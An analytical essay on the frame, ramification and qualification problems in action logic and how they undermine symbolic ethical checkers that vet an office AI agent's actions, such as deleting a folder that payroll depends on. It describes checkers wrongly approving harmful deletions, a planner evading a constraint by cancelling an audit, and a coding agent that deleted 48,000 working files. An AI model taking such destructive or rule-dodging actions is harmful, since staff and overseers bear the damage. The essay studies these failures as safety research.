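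Default rules also came back into use. In *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Lifschitz traces the history of a rule that Reiter proposed in 1980: if a fluent was true before an action, and nothing contradicts its still being true, we can conclude that it is still true. If Alice is in a room and Bob enters, the rule leaves Alice in the room. Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott tested a rule about abnormality and never refuted Reiter's. By 2001 Reiter's rule was part of the RCS Advisor, a program for checking whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre after several parts of its control system had failed. One line of that program lets a wire keep its value from one moment to the next unless the program can show otherwise.

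*From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) credits successor-state axioms with solving the representational part of the frame problem, and distinguishes this from the inferential part, which is the work of deriving what stays the same. The inferential part is no obstacle to judging a single deletion over 50 fluents. Schubert also showed that the STRIPS shortcut of leaving untouched facts alone follows from closure axioms by ordinary logic, so a checker can use the shortcut for speed and still justify it logically.

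The middle step of Reiter's derivation assumes that γ⁺ and γ⁻ leave nothing out. Pednault had called this the causal completeness assumption. Vo and Foo call a slightly weaker version "domain omniscience", because it assumes the reasoner knows everything in the domain that could change a fluent. The engineers who described the Shuttle's control system came close to knowing this because people had designed and documented the system, but no comparable documentation exists of who relies on which folder.

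Schubert accepted closure axioms but thought Reiter's assumption too strong even for some simple worlds. A robot that goes to a table ends up next to it, but may also end up next to a nearby chair. It is therefore false that the robot comes to be next to a thing if and only if it goes to that thing. It does so only if it goes to that thing or to something near it. In such cases, a modeller knows some sufficient conditions for a change and some necessary ones, but the two differ.

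The assumption also applies to what other people do. Brachman and Levesque (2005) note, among other limitations, that the basic notation cannot represent hidden actions by others or two actions at once. So if the extractor finds on Monday that nobody needs old_reports, that value persists until some action in the model changes it. An auditor's letter on Tuesday would not change the value, because the letter is not in the model.

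Schubert argues that the assumption does not require godlike knowledge when it covers a small place and a short time. Someone in the room usually knows what happened there, and a planner can make the assumption true by keeping other people from interfering. An office agent could do some of this by locking the folder between the check and the deletion. The lock would keep colleagues from editing the files during that time, but a colleague could still come to need them.

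### How a missing effect becomes a proof of safety

Suppose old_reports contains a table of bank details that the monthly payroll report reads. If the agent deletes the folder, the report breaks and people are not paid on time. The office has a rule against this, which forbids any action that stops the report from working. The extractor has seen the folder names but not the link between them. It therefore writes down one way to break the report, deleting the payroll folder, and one way to mend it. Reiter's method turns this into:

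```
report_works(do(a,s)) ≡ a = repair_report
                        ∨ (report_works(s) ∧ a ≠ delete(payroll))
```

The agent proposes delete(old_reports), and the checker reasons as follows:

1. The report works now, according to the extractor.
2. The proposed action is delete(old_reports), which is a different action from delete(payroll).
3. Therefore the report still works after the action, and the rule is satisfied.

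Each step is valid, and the conclusion is false. The correct axiom would have had delete(old_reports) as a second way to break the report.

McCarthy and Hayes's original method uses frame axioms, so someone has to state separately that deleting old_reports leaves the report working. If nobody does, the checker can prove neither that the report still works nor that it breaks, and a cautious system would stop and ask. Under Reiter's axiom, the missing entry instead lets the checker prove that the report is safe.

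The other solutions do not protect against an effect that the extractor has overlooked. STRIPS copies report_works into the next state because it is not on the action's delete list. Reiter's default rule keeps it because nothing contradicts it. Circumscription keeps it because a broken report would be an unnecessary abnormality. They were all designed to let people leave out non-effects, so they have to treat an overlooked effect as a non-effect.

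Having a language model write out all 940 frame axioms would not solve this either. A model without information about the bank details would presumably write that deleting old_reports leaves the report working. But the false claim would be written down, so somebody from payroll might spot it.

Known doubts are much easier to handle. Suppose the extractor suspects a link and writes that deleting a folder breaks the payroll report if the report reads that folder, but leaves open whether it reads old_reports. Reiter's axiom then leaves the outcome open too, and a checker that insists on proof will refuse the deletion. Circumscription can do worse. In Schubert's example, a robot drops an object that would break if it were fragile, and nobody knows whether it is. Because breaking is abnormal, minimising abnormality implies that the object did not break, and hence that it was not fragile. By the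 same reasoning, a checker would conclude that the payroll report does not read old_reports, because nobody had said that it does.

When the extractor invents a harmful effect, the error tends to be easier to find than when it omits one, because the checker refuses an innocent action and the user who wanted it has a reason to complain. A wrongly approved deletion goes unnoticed until payday. An invented benefit, such as an automatic backup that doesn't exist, is as dangerous as an omitted harm. Schubert is generally unconcerned about mistaken axioms because a reasoner can revise them later. If a wall he painted blue turns green as it dries, he will correct his beliefs about the paint. The office can also correct its axiom, but only after the bank details have been lost.

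### Treating unlisted effects as unknown

The checker could instead stop assuming that action descriptions are complete and treat any fluent a description doesn't mention as unknown after the action. It would then no longer prove that the payroll report survives, which is an improvement.

However, it could no longer prove that anything else survives either. For example, the description of a harmless action, such as sending a colleague a birthday greeting, lists perhaps three changes, including a new message in the outbox. The other 47 fluents become unknown, including exists(payroll) and report_works. A checker that requires proof that no needed folder disappears must therefore refuse the greeting. It can approve an action only if the listed effects make every protected fluent true or if there was nothing to protect, which is almost never the case for a useful action.

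The checker could instead approve anything it cannot prove harmful. The greeting then passes, but so does the deletion, because the extractor never recorded the harm.

| Fluents the description omits | Condition for approval | Greeting | Deletion that breaks the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Proof that no rule is broken | Approved | Wrongly approved |
| Unknown | Proof that no rule is broken | Wrongly refused | Refused |
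| Unknown | No proof that a rule is broken | Approved | Wrongly approved |

To tell the two actions apart, the checker needs information about what the greeting leaves unchanged. That information could come from a frame axiom for each pair, which again requires all 940 axioms, or from a closure axiom for each fluent, which again requires an assumption of completeness.

Schubert's separation of necessary from sufficient conditions allows a weaker assumption. The office might state that the payroll report stops working only if somebody deletes or edits a file, without specifying which file. The checker can then approve the greeting, which does neither, and hold back a deletion, which might break the report, until somebody has looked at it. This is clearly better than either extreme, and the extractor needs much less information because it has to identify the kinds of action that could do damage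 but not the folder the report reads.

It has two drawbacks. Every deletion now has to wait for a person, even when the folder really is rubbish. The list of kinds can also be incomplete, since an expired password would stop the report just as a deleted file would.

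## The ramification problem: harm through indirect effects

The direct effects of deleting the folder old_reports, a missing folder and more free disk space, are harmless in themselves. The harm comes on payday, when the payroll report fails because the bank details it needs were in that folder. Moral rules mostly protect things like people's pay, health and privacy, while an agent's actions change files and settings, so a checker has to work out how those changes affect what the rules protect. The Conversation's *Why robots need to be able to say no* gives the example of a robot that throws a ball out of a window. The ball might land harmlessly in a yard or make a driver swerve and crash.

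The chain from action to harm can be long. In *Ramification and Causality*, Thielscher (1997) imagines that someone flips a switch and a light goes out. A person in the dark room then walks into a chair, which falls into a television set, which implodes and sets off the fire alarm.

Listing every indirect effect in an action's description would make the description far too long. Suppose one switch belongs to ten circuits, each with its own second switch and bulb. Thielscher calculates that a full description of flipping the shared switch needs 2,048 separate entries, one for each combination of switch positions. Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, makes the same point about computer programs. In a large program, it is hard to list everything that changes when one pointer (a variable that refers to a place in memory) gets a new value,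 although the principle is simply that any other pointer to the same place changes too.

It makes sense to list only the direct effects of each action and derive the indirect effects from general laws. For example, the law "a report breaks when a folder it reads disappears" applies to every report and every folder. It also covers moving or renaming a folder, so those actions need no extra rules about broken reports.

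### Constraints that let the wrong side give way

Early attempts wrote these general laws as state constraints, formulas that must be true in every possible state. Thielscher's example is a circuit with a battery, two switches and a bulb:

```
light ≡ sw1 ∧ sw2      the light is on if and only if both switches are closed
```

At the start, switch 1 is open, switch 2 is closed and the light is off. Then someone closes switch 1. If nothing else changed, both switches would be closed with the light off, which violates the constraint. People expect the light to come on, but the constraint is also satisfied if switch 2 springs open and the light stays off. Minimising change doesn't rule out the second outcome, because exactly one thing besides switch 1 changes in each case.

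The constraint supports inferences in every direction, but only some of them go from cause to effect. An electrician who sees switch 1 closed and the bulb dark can conclude that switch 2 is open, but closing switch 1 doesn't open switch 2. McCain and Turner (1997), in *Causal Theories of Action and Change*, observe that a state constraint rules out certain states without giving information about causes.

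The same thing happens in the office. Let reads(x) mean that the payroll report takes data from folder x. A natural constraint is that a working report has all the folders it reads:

```
report_works ∧ reads(x) → exists(x)
```

After delete(old_reports), the constraint holds if the report stops working, but it also holds if the report stops reading old_reports and keeps working. The second outcome is absurd, but the checker cannot rule it out, so it cannot prove that the report breaks. If it approves whatever it cannot prove harmful, it will approve the deletion even though the extractor found the link between the report and old_reports.

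Writing a moral rule as a state constraint is even worse. *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* (McCain and Turner, 1995) simplifies an example from *State Constraints Revisited* (Lin and Reiter, 1994). An emperor decrees that at most one of two blocks may be yellow. The second block is already yellow, and somebody wants to paint the first one yellow. If the decree works like the law about the light, painting the first block yellow changes the colour of the second.

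Suppose an extractor encodes the office's rule as "every needed folder exists" and the agent proposes to delete payroll. The logic can satisfy this constraint by deriving that nobody needs payroll any more. No needed folder is then missing from the next state, so the checker reports no violation. Lin and Reiter distinguished constraints that produce indirect effects from constraints that act as hidden preconditions, such as the emperor's decree.

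One early solution to the switch problem was to sort fluents into those that tend to persist, such as switch positions, and those that change in response to them, such as whether the light is on. Thielscher argues that some fluents don't belong to a fixed category. A switch normally stays where it is, but in a circuit with a relay, one switch can move another.

### Causal laws

The lasting fix was to write the direction of causation into the laws. *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* (Lin, 1995) added a predicate Caused(p, v, s), which is true if something causes fluent p to have truth value v in state s. A modeller can use it to write direct effects, such as that loading a gun causes it to be loaded. A modeller can also write that a switch being up causes a lamp to be on, which lets the logic derive indirect effects.

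McCain and Turner's version is easy to follow by hand. Earlier theories counted a change as an indirect effect if the action implied it, and they require that the action cause it. Their causal laws are rules that work only from left to right:

```
sw1 ∧ sw2 ⇒  light
¬sw1      ⇒ ¬light
¬sw2      ⇒ ¬light
```

To test a possible next state, take the action's direct effects together with every fact that has the same value as before. Then apply the rules. The state passes only if this produces all of it and nothing that contradicts it. Here is the test for the two states that the constraint could not separate:

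| | The light comes on | Switch 2 springs open |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Switch 1 closed | Switch 1 closed |
| Same as before | Switch 2 closed | Light off |
| Added by the rules | Light on | Nothing |
| Left without a cause | Nothing | Switch 2 open |
| Result | Accepted | Rejected |

Thielscher's method works forward from the action. Each causal relationship has the form "this change causes that change, if a certain condition holds". The program computes the direct effects, then applies the relationships one at a time until the state satisfies all the constraints. It also records which changes have occurred. For example, if a spring joins two switches so that they cannot both be closed, closing either one should push the other open. In both cases the program passes through the same impossible state, with both switches closed, so it needs the record to determine which switch should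 open.

The modeller supplies the constraints and a list of which fluents can influence which others, and Thielscher's procedure generates these relationships from them. For ten circuits on a shared switch, it generates 40 relationships in place of the 2,048 entries. For the payroll constraint, the modeller would record that a folder's existence can influence whether the report works but cannot influence whether the report reads the folder. The procedure then generates one relationship: the loss of folder x causes the report to fail if the report reads x.

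A checker built for ordinary effect lists can also use such laws. Lin's 2003 program compiles direct effects and causal rules into complete STRIPS-style effect lists, as well as axioms in Reiter's form. For example, to describe a robot stacking block 1 on block 2, the modeller writes only that block 1 is now on block 2. The program adds that block 1 is no longer on the table and that the top of block 2 is no longer clear. It needs a finite list of objects, which is not hard to supply for the folders on an office disk.

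### From the folder to payday

With causal laws, the route from old_reports to unpaid staff looks like this:

```
delete(x)          causes  ¬exists(x)
¬exists(x)         causes  link_broken      if reads(x)
link_broken        causes  ¬report_works
¬report_works      causes  ¬staff_paid      if it is payday and nobody pays by hand
```

The first line is the action's direct effect, and the other three are laws about the office. If reads(old_reports) is true in the model, the checker can follow the chain to the end and report each step to the person who asked for the deletion.

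If any link is missing, the derivation stops there and, by inertia, the staff are still paid in the model. Thielscher concedes in a footnote that nobody can expect to derive an effect if the formal description contains no hint of it.

In the previous section, the extractor had to list every action that could break the payroll report. Now it needs some general causal laws and some particular facts instead. A language model should be able to supply the laws, since its training text probably includes a lot about broken links and late wages. It won't have learned that this report reads from this folder, because that fact is found only in the office. But a program can search the report's formulas for folder names, and it's much easier to ask for that search once a law has made clear that the answer matters.

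Timing is a separate difficulty. The link breaks at once, but the staff go unpaid only at the end of the month. Thielscher suggests that a single step should cover whatever happens until someone has a chance to intervene. By that standard, payday belongs to a later step, since somebody in payroll might notice the broken report and fix it before then. A checker that applies the rule "staff must be paid" only to the next state will therefore approve the deletion, even with a perfect set of laws. The office could add a rule against breaking the report, but it would have to foresee the harm. The checker could instead simulate the whole month, but it would need a model of what the people in payroll will do.

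### What Weld and Etzioni's robot may not disturb

Weld and Etzioni, whose file-deleting robot was the ancestor of the folder example, gave their planner two kinds of constraint. In both definitions, C is a condition such as "file x is on tape or still exists", and the planner applies it to each file separately:

```
dont-disturb(C)   if C is true at the start,
                  it is true after every step of the plan
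restore(C)        if C is true at the start, it is true when the plan ends,
                  unless the goal requires C to be false
```

A dont-disturb constraint overrides human orders. If the robot is told to free disk space and can only do so by destroying irreplaceable files, it must refuse. A restore constraint keeps things tidy, for example by having the robot recompress a file after reading it, and human orders override it.

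When the planner checks an action against a dont-disturb constraint, it computes the condition under which each effect would violate the constraint. For deleting paper.tex, the condition is that the file is not on tape. Unless a violation is impossible, the planner has four options:

1. **Disavow.** The effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new damage.
2. **Confront.** The effect occurs only under some condition, and the planner makes sure that the condition is false when the action runs.
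3. **Evade.** The planner arranges for the constraint to stay true in some other way, for instance by archiving the file first.
4. **Refuse.** The planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

A planner that can revise a plan to avoid harm is more useful than a check that only gives a verdict. Suppose the office protects report_works with a dont-disturb constraint, and the description of delete(old_reports) includes the effect "if the report reads old_reports, it stops working". The planner could confront this effect, that is, make its condition false, by copying the bank details into the payroll folder and pointing the report there before deleting old_reports. This would free the disk space, and the staff would still be paid.

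Evasion can also go wrong. Under the constraint "nobody needs folder x, or folder x exists", the planner could evade by cancelling the accountant's audit, because nobody would then need the folder. This is the norm avoidance that Alcaraz describes, and the planner would routinely search for it. The tape constraint is safer because, once the file is gone, only a copy made beforehand can satisfy it.

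For restore constraints, the planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, then adds clean-up goals for whatever that plan disturbs, abandoning any it cannot achieve. Weld and Etzioni admit that if two actions would both reach the goal and the planner chooses the one whose mess is permanent, it doesn't go back and try the other. They found no such case in the settings they investigated, where most actions were easy to reverse.

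They had considered giving the agent a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, but worried that the agent might have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. Their test takes less computation because the time for each check grows only with the number of effects and the length of the constraint.

The method takes little computation partly because Weld and Etzioni banned general laws from the world model, which, in their words, "sidesteps the ramification problem". Without such laws, the description of moving a block off another one must state that the lower block is now clear, even though anyone could work that out. They call this unpalatable but standard. If the description of delete(old_reports) omits the effect on the report, the planner has nothing to compare with the constraint and never considers confrontation, evasion or refusal. Lin's compiler could fill in such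 effects from causal laws, so the restriction is no longer a serious obstacle. A serious obstacle that remains is the assumption that the agent has complete and correct information, which Weld and Etzioni ended their paper by asking how to weaken.

They also left open how to handle resources that a task legitimately uses up. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a rule against breaking eggs would wrongly forbid it. The rule should instead forbid breaking more eggs than necessary, but checking that might again require comparing every plan.

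### Penalties that need no list of harms

Later researchers tried to discourage side effects without listing each one. They compared the world after an action with the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing, and subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward based on how much the two differed.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2018) proposed relative reachability, which measures how many states the agent can no longer get to. Let R(x, y) run from 0 to 1 according to how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. If s′ is the state after doing nothing, s is the state after the action, and there are N possible states, the penalty is:

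```
penalty = (1/N) × the sum, over every state y, of max(R(s′, y) − R(s, y), 0)
```

To apply this to the folder, suppose the model has two fluents, one for whether old_reports exists and one for whether the payroll report is running. The agent can switch the report off and on, and R is 1 for a reachable state and 0 for any other.

| World model | States within reach if the agent waits | States within reach after the deletion | Penalty |
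|---|---|---|---|
| No link between folder and report | 4 | 2 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| The report can run only if the folder exists | 3 | 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| No link, but a backup of the folder exists | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The top row is encouraging because the deletion gets a substantial penalty for being irreversible, even if the extractor misses the link. A rule about needed folders would have allowed it. Unfortunately, a folder of real rubbish gets the same 0.50 penalty, so a limit strict enough to protect the bank details would also stop the agent from clearing the disk. And if the extractor wrongly reports the backup in the bottom row, the deletion gets no penalty even though it is still dangerous.

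Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli (2020) proposed attainable utility preservation. It gives the agent extra goals and penalises any action that raises or lowers its ability to achieve them, compared with doing nothing. In small simulated worlds, randomly generated goals were enough for the agent to avoid several kinds of damage. In the office, a goal such as "print the payroll report" would expose the harm in deleting old_reports, provided the model includes the link between them.

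An agent can learn these values by trial and error rather than from a written model. When it practises in a simulator, the simulator serves as its world model and has the same gaps if nobody has built the payroll link into it. Practising in the real office would require the agent to delete real folders to learn which deletions cause harm.

Both methods also treat the agent's own options as a stand-in for what people care about. If payroll can send the wages a week late, the state "the staff have been paid" is still reachable, so the penalty is small, even though an employee may have missed a rent payment by then. I therefore don't expect either penalty to replace rules about harm, but either could help a checker decide which deletions to hold for human review.

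### How well language models derived indirect effects in 2024

One could ask a language model to work out the indirect effects instead of giving the laws to a symbolic program. Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *ActionReasoningBench*, using eight standard planning domains, such as stacking blocks and driving trucks. They described each domain in English and added fluents that change only through other fluents, in chains up to four levels deep. For example, a block is clear if no other block is on it, and it is stable if it is clear and on the table. A model then read a sequence of 1, 10 or 19 actions and answered questions about the result.

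GPT-4o got none of the open-ended questions about these domains right. The reasoning model o1-preview got 18.4 percent. Both did better when they only had to answer true or false, where guessing would score about half:

| Number of actions | GPT-4o, open answer | o1-preview, open answer | GPT-4o, true or false | o1-preview, true or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 25% | 81% | 86% |
| 10 | 0% | 23% | 57% | 79% |
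| 19 | 0% | 8% | 57% | 71% |

The samples are so small that the apparent decline with longer sequences could easily be chance. The margins of error that Handa and colleagues report imply that o1-preview's 18.4 percent was 7 correct answers out of 38. Both models are also long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

On the original domains, without the added laws, GPT-4o correctly answered 82.5 percent of open questions about the effects of a single action. With the laws, it often left out the fluents that changed indirectly, even though the description explained them. Handa and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the usual effects of actions from these public domains and was repeating them. The o1-preview model found most of the indirect effects but omitted some from its final answers, and had particular trouble with facts that had become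 false. Such omissions are serious for an ethical check, which could miss that the report no longer works.

A later method, ProRAC, has the model update the state one action at a time. A hybrid check has a symbolic solver derive the state instead. This should remove the errors that GPT-4o and o1-preview made in applying laws they had been given, because symbolic solvers apply such laws reliably. Handa and colleagues used one to compute the states behind their questions. But their benchmark's descriptions stated every law, while an extractor in the office has to identify, without being told, that the payroll report depends on an old folder.

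## The qualification problem: preconditions that cannot all be listed

In the office examples so far, every action the agent attempted has worked, and some ethical verdicts depend on that. Suppose the office relaxes its rule and lets the agent delete a needed folder as long as it can restore the folder later. The agent proposes to delete old_reports and restore it from the backup if anyone complains. The only precondition the extractor has listed for restoring a folder is that the backup service has copied it. The service copied old_reports three years ago, so the checker approves the plan. But the service discards copies after two years, so the agent can't restore the folder when the accountant asks for it.

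Adding "the copy has not expired" to the preconditions would still leave the list incomplete. Restoring a folder also requires a working network, a valid password, the right encryption key and enough free disk space, among other things.

McCarthy named this the qualification problem in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977). One of his examples was crossing a river in a diesel boat, which requires, among other things, that no passing hawk drop a cow turd onto the exhaust stack. In *Circumscription*, he instead used a rowboat, which needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. He observed that each added condition makes the rule for using a boat harder to apply, and that anyone can still think of another.

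The best-known example, also McCarthy's, is starting a car. The driver needs the key, fuel, a connected battery, and a tailpipe with no potato in it. Drivers don't check the tailpipe, and Thielscher points out in *The Qualification Problem* that checking would not guarantee that the pipe stayed clear, because somebody could block it while the driver walked round to the front door.

In *Reasoning About Action II* (1988), Ginsberg and Smith split the qualification problem into three difficulties: there may be too many conditions to write down, there may be too many to check each time, and the modeller's vocabulary may be unable to express some of them. They offered a solution to the first two and expressly set aside the third.

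### Assuming that nothing is wrong

McCarthy proposed saying that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and then assuming that nothing does. For the backup, this takes one general line and one line for each obstacle that somebody has thought of:

```
possible(restore(x), s) ≡ copied(x, s) ∧ ¬ab(restore(x), s)
expired(x, s) → ab(restore(x), s)
```

Here ab(restore(x), s) means that something abnormal stops anyone from restoring x in state s. The logic minimizes abnormalities through circumscription or default rules. If nothing in the model indicates an obstacle, it follows that the agent can restore the folder. If somebody adds that the copy has expired, the conclusion no longer follows.

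In the top line, the checker must establish copied(x) before relying on the restoration, but it assumes without proof that there are no abnormalities. Whoever writes the model therefore makes a safety decision when choosing whether to treat expiry as a precondition or an abnormality. If "the copy is less than two years old" had been an ordinary precondition, the checker would have stopped the plan until somebody looked up the date.

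Vladimir Lifschitz found a flaw in McCarthy's method in 1987. It resembles the gun that unloads itself. Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, gives a simple version in which somebody puts a potato in the tailpipe and then tries to start the engine. Either action could fail for some abnormal reason. Minimising abnormality leaves two histories:

| | Expected history | Anomalous history |
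|---|---|---|
| Put the potato in | Works | Fails for no known reason |
| Start the engine | Fails because of the potato | Works |
| Only abnormality | Something stops the engine | Something stops the potato |

Each history has one abnormality, so the logic does not favor the sensible one. The same problem could arise in the office example. Suppose the agent proposes to cancel the backup contract, delete old_reports, and restore it on request. In the expected history, the cancellation makes restoring impossible, but in the anomalous one, the cancellation fails without explanation and the copy survives. A checker that approves whatever it cannot prove harmful would approve this plan, even though the model includes the effect of cancelling.

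A checker that requires proof that an action is possible has the opposite problem. In another of Thielscher's examples, a robot can glue a block to a table or move it onto another block. Nothing is wrong at the start, so it should be able to do either. But the logic also allows histories in which the block, the glue or the robot's gripper is faulty from the beginning, because an early fault removes the need for a later one. Every action is impossible in at least one history, so a robot that required proof would never act.

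Thielscher repairs this by treating "something abnormal blocks this action" as a fluent that is false at the start by default and changes afterwards only if something causes it to. The potato causes the engine to fail, but nothing causes the potato to be unusable, so only the expected history remains. When an action fails unexpectedly, the agent can use the same theory to find out why. A modeller can rank the explanations, for instance by stating that a faulty gripper is more likely than a block stuck to the table. A robot that drops a block once can treat this as an accident and try again, then conclude after a second drop that it cannot carry that block. Thielscher also allows for "miraculous" failures, which no abnormality in the model can explain.

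This solves the problem of anomalous histories, and Thielscher reports that a programming language based on the theory has controlled robots successfully. The theory does not help with the expired copy if nobody mentioned expiry. It would let the agent reason sensibly about the failure after trying the restoration, but the folder would already be gone.

### Preconditions that follow from general laws

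Some preconditions do not need to be listed because other parts of the model imply them. In Ginsberg and Smith's approach, the modeller states which general constraints can block each action. The program first computes the action's result ignoring those constraints. If the result violates one of them, the action is impossible.

Suppose the office disk holds 1,000 gigabytes, and colleagues have filled most of the space that the agent freed:

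```
files on the disk now            950 GB
old_reports, if restored        + 80 GB
total                          1,030 GB     more than the disk can hold
```

The program concludes that the agent cannot restore the folder, although nobody listed free space as a precondition of restoring. The same constraint also implies that copying, downloading and unpacking files require free space. Ginsberg and Smith calculated that a complete list of such conditions can grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain. Their method needs no such list and takes essentially no extra time to confirm that nothing blocks an action.

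Someone still has to specify which constraints block an action and which cause further effects. An engine cannot run with a blocked exhaust, but that law alone does not determine whether turning the key does nothing or blows out the potato in the tailpipe. Ginsberg and Smith remark that a potato in one of the space shuttle's nozzles would surely not have prevented a launch. A backup program that runs out of space might stop, or it might delete the oldest files to make room. A checker needs this information because the oldest files could be next on the accountant's list.

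Winslett (1988), in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, argued that Ginsberg and Smith's system fails to solve any of the frame, ramification and qualification problems, apparently because it does not distinguish the state of the world from a description of that state. Her objection concerns their method of computing an action's result. Ginsberg and Smith had noted that one could derive preconditions from constraints without that method. Lin and Reiter did this in 1994, in the work that separated the emperor's decree about yellow blocks from constraints that produce indirect effects.

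A derived precondition is only as good as the laws it is derived from, and some preconditions don't follow from any law in the model. For example, a bookcase may be too heavy for the robot to move, and someone has to state that explicitly. Ginsberg and Smith thought such cases were rare because a law like "the robot cannot move heavy objects" would usually cover them. That seems optimistic for an office, where a restoration may depend on whether one particular invoice was paid.

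### Obstacles that the model has no words for

A symbolic checker can deduce that a restoration will not fit on the disk if its model contains the folder sizes and the disk's capacity. But it cannot deduce that the backup service has closed the office's account if the model contains nothing about invoices or contracts.

The abnormality predicate ab(restore(x), s) covers any obstacle, including unknown ones. McCarthy thought it important to be able to speak of "something wrong with the boat" without saying what. But the predicate provides no evidence about whether an obstacle exists, so it does not fill this gap. A conclusion that nothing is abnormal establishes only that nothing in the model implies an abnormality. McCarthy described such conclusions as conjectures that the facts considered include all the relevant ones.

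Probabilities help when someone has counted the failures. In an example from Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, a command to shut down a computer works with probability 0.9 and leaves it running with probability 0.1. An office with good records could model restoration in the same way, and the failure probability would include failures whose causes nobody had identified.

However, a separate failure probability for each action doesn't show whether the failures share a cause. Suppose the agent deletes ten folders, each with a 0.1 chance that restoring it will fail. The chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but it could be close to one in ten if they all depend on one contract that may have lapsed. The modeller can represent this dependence only if they have already thought of the contract.

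McCarthy objected that people form a picture of the normal situation before they consider sea monsters and hidden bridges, let alone assign them probabilities, so some other method must supply that picture. Vo and Foo reject the cruder remedy of listing failure, without a probability, as a possible outcome of every action. A reasoner that did this could not conclude that an action will normally succeed when nothing suggests otherwise.

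The remaining option is to learn from failure. *On Action Theory Change* (Varzinczak, 2010) describes an agent that believes it can always buy coffee from a machine if it has a token. It then encounters a blackout and, on another day, a machine that has run out of cups, where the purchase goes through but the coffee spills onto the shelf. The paper provides algorithms for correcting the agent's laws after such surprises while changing as little else as possible. This works well for coffee, but an ethical checker that learned about expired backups this way would do so only after someone had lost a folder.

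### Less settled than the frame problem

McCarthy once conjectured that the frame problem might be a special case of the qualification problem, so that a good solution to the latter might solve both. Logicians instead found several satisfactory solutions to the technical frame problem and, according to Vo and Foo, largely ignored the qualification problem, with a few exceptions.

The best-known solutions to the frame problem avoid the qualification problem. According to Vo and Foo, every solution based on ordinary logic, including Reiter's, assumes that actions always succeed. But a reasoner who discovers a potato in the tailpipe must give up the conclusion that the car will start. A solution to the qualification problem therefore needs a logic that can withdraw conclusions, and such logics had already run into the Yale shooting problem, where they allowed the unintended conclusion that a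 loaded gun unloads itself.

Researchers also disagree about what would count as a solution. Lin and Reiter used "qualification problem" to mean deriving preconditions from constraints. Vo and Foo call that a special case, and Thielscher excludes it. His reason is that derived preconditions must be proved for a plan to be correct, while McCarthy was concerned with conditions that an agent can take for granted. Vo and Foo criticise Thielscher for considering only whether an action can run, and not whether each of its effects will follow. This criticism seems unfair, since Thielscher's *The Qualification Problem* has a section on actions that run without their usual effects. Vo and Foo also doubt that his combination of circumscription and default logic is free of other anomalies, and this objection is harder to dismiss.

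Thielscher treats only the problem of representation, and leaves open how an agent could avoid considering the countless possible obstacles until there is some sign of one. Kvarnström and Doherty (2000), in *Tackling the Qualification Problem Using Fluent Dependency Constraints*, call the qualification problem a "particularly difficult class of related problems". Varzinczak does not assume any solution to it, citing its widely acknowledged difficulty.

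### What a wrong precondition does to a verdict

Models in Reiter's style usually state preconditions with "if and only if", which combines two claims. Varzinczak keeps them apart, and the distinction makes the possible errors easier to see:

```
possible(restore(x), s) → copied(x, s)     the copy is necessary
copied(x, s) → possible(restore(x), s)     the copy is enough
```

The extractor that overlooked expiry correctly listed a copy as necessary but wrongly treated it as sufficient. An extractor can also invent a precondition that isn't necessary, such as a manager's signature to restore a folder. In a third kind of error, the action runs but does something other than what the model lists.

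The damage depends on whether the action threatens what the rules protect or helps to protect it:

| Error | Harmful action, such as deleting a needed folder | Protective action, such as restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | Usually a needless refusal, since the attempt would have failed | Approval of a plan whose safeguard will not work |
| Invented precondition | Refusal or approval, depending on how the model treats impossible actions | Refusal of a safeguard that would have worked |
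| Different effects | Approval of damage that the model omits | Approval of a safeguard that runs but protects nothing |

Missing preconditions are dangerous mainly when they belong to protective actions. If the model omits a condition on restoring data, the checker approves "delete, then restore if anyone complains" even though the restoration will fail. If the model instead omits a condition on deleting, such as a password the agent doesn't have, the checker refuses the plan because it predicts a deletion that cannot happen, and this unnecessary refusal does little harm.

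**Invented preconditions** can block urgent actions. Suppose a thief takes a laptop that can open the payroll files, and the agent proposes to lock the owner's account. The extractor outputs a rule that locking an account requires a manager's approval, though the office lets anyone do it in an emergency. The manager is on a plane and can't approve the lock, so the checker blocks it. The thief can then read the files, but an ethical rule that covers only the changes an agent makes won't count the agent's failure to act as a violation.

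An invented precondition can also lead the checker to approve a harmful action. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe two ways to model an attempt to delete a file that does not exist, both reasonable in that case: the modeller can forbid the action, or allow it and have it change nothing. Suppose the extractor wrongly adds the precondition that a folder cannot be deleted while someone has it open, and a colleague has the payroll folder open. A checker that uses the first model blocks the deletion, but one that uses the second predicts that nothing will change and approves it. On many computers, the command would then delete the folder even though it is open.

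When an action still occurs but has a **different effect**, the condition belongs on the effect instead of the action. Thielscher gives the example of a robot that lifts a slippery block, which slides out of its gripper and lands on the table. Vo and Foo imagine a gunman whose victim wears a bulletproof jacket. "No jacket" should not be a precondition of shooting, because the gun still goes off, makes a noise and uses up a bullet.

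The same mistake in the office could hide a serious harm. If the extractor lists "the copy is intact" as a precondition of restoring, the model implies that nobody can restore from a damaged copy. In reality the program may run and overwrite good files with bad ones. The model should contain this instead:

```
restore(x) causes  usable(x)     if the copy of x is intact
restore(x) causes  ¬usable(x)    if the copy of x is damaged
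```

A similar problem arose when the coding agent followed pointers out of its test folder and deleted 48,000 working files. Its command ran successfully but had effects the agent had not predicted.

### If the checker only forbids attempts

A defender of hybrid checks could reply that a checker doesn't need to predict whether an action will succeed. The office can forbid the agent to try to delete payroll, whether or not the attempt would work. AgenticRei, the policy engine of Joshi and colleagues, evaluates tool calls in roughly this way.

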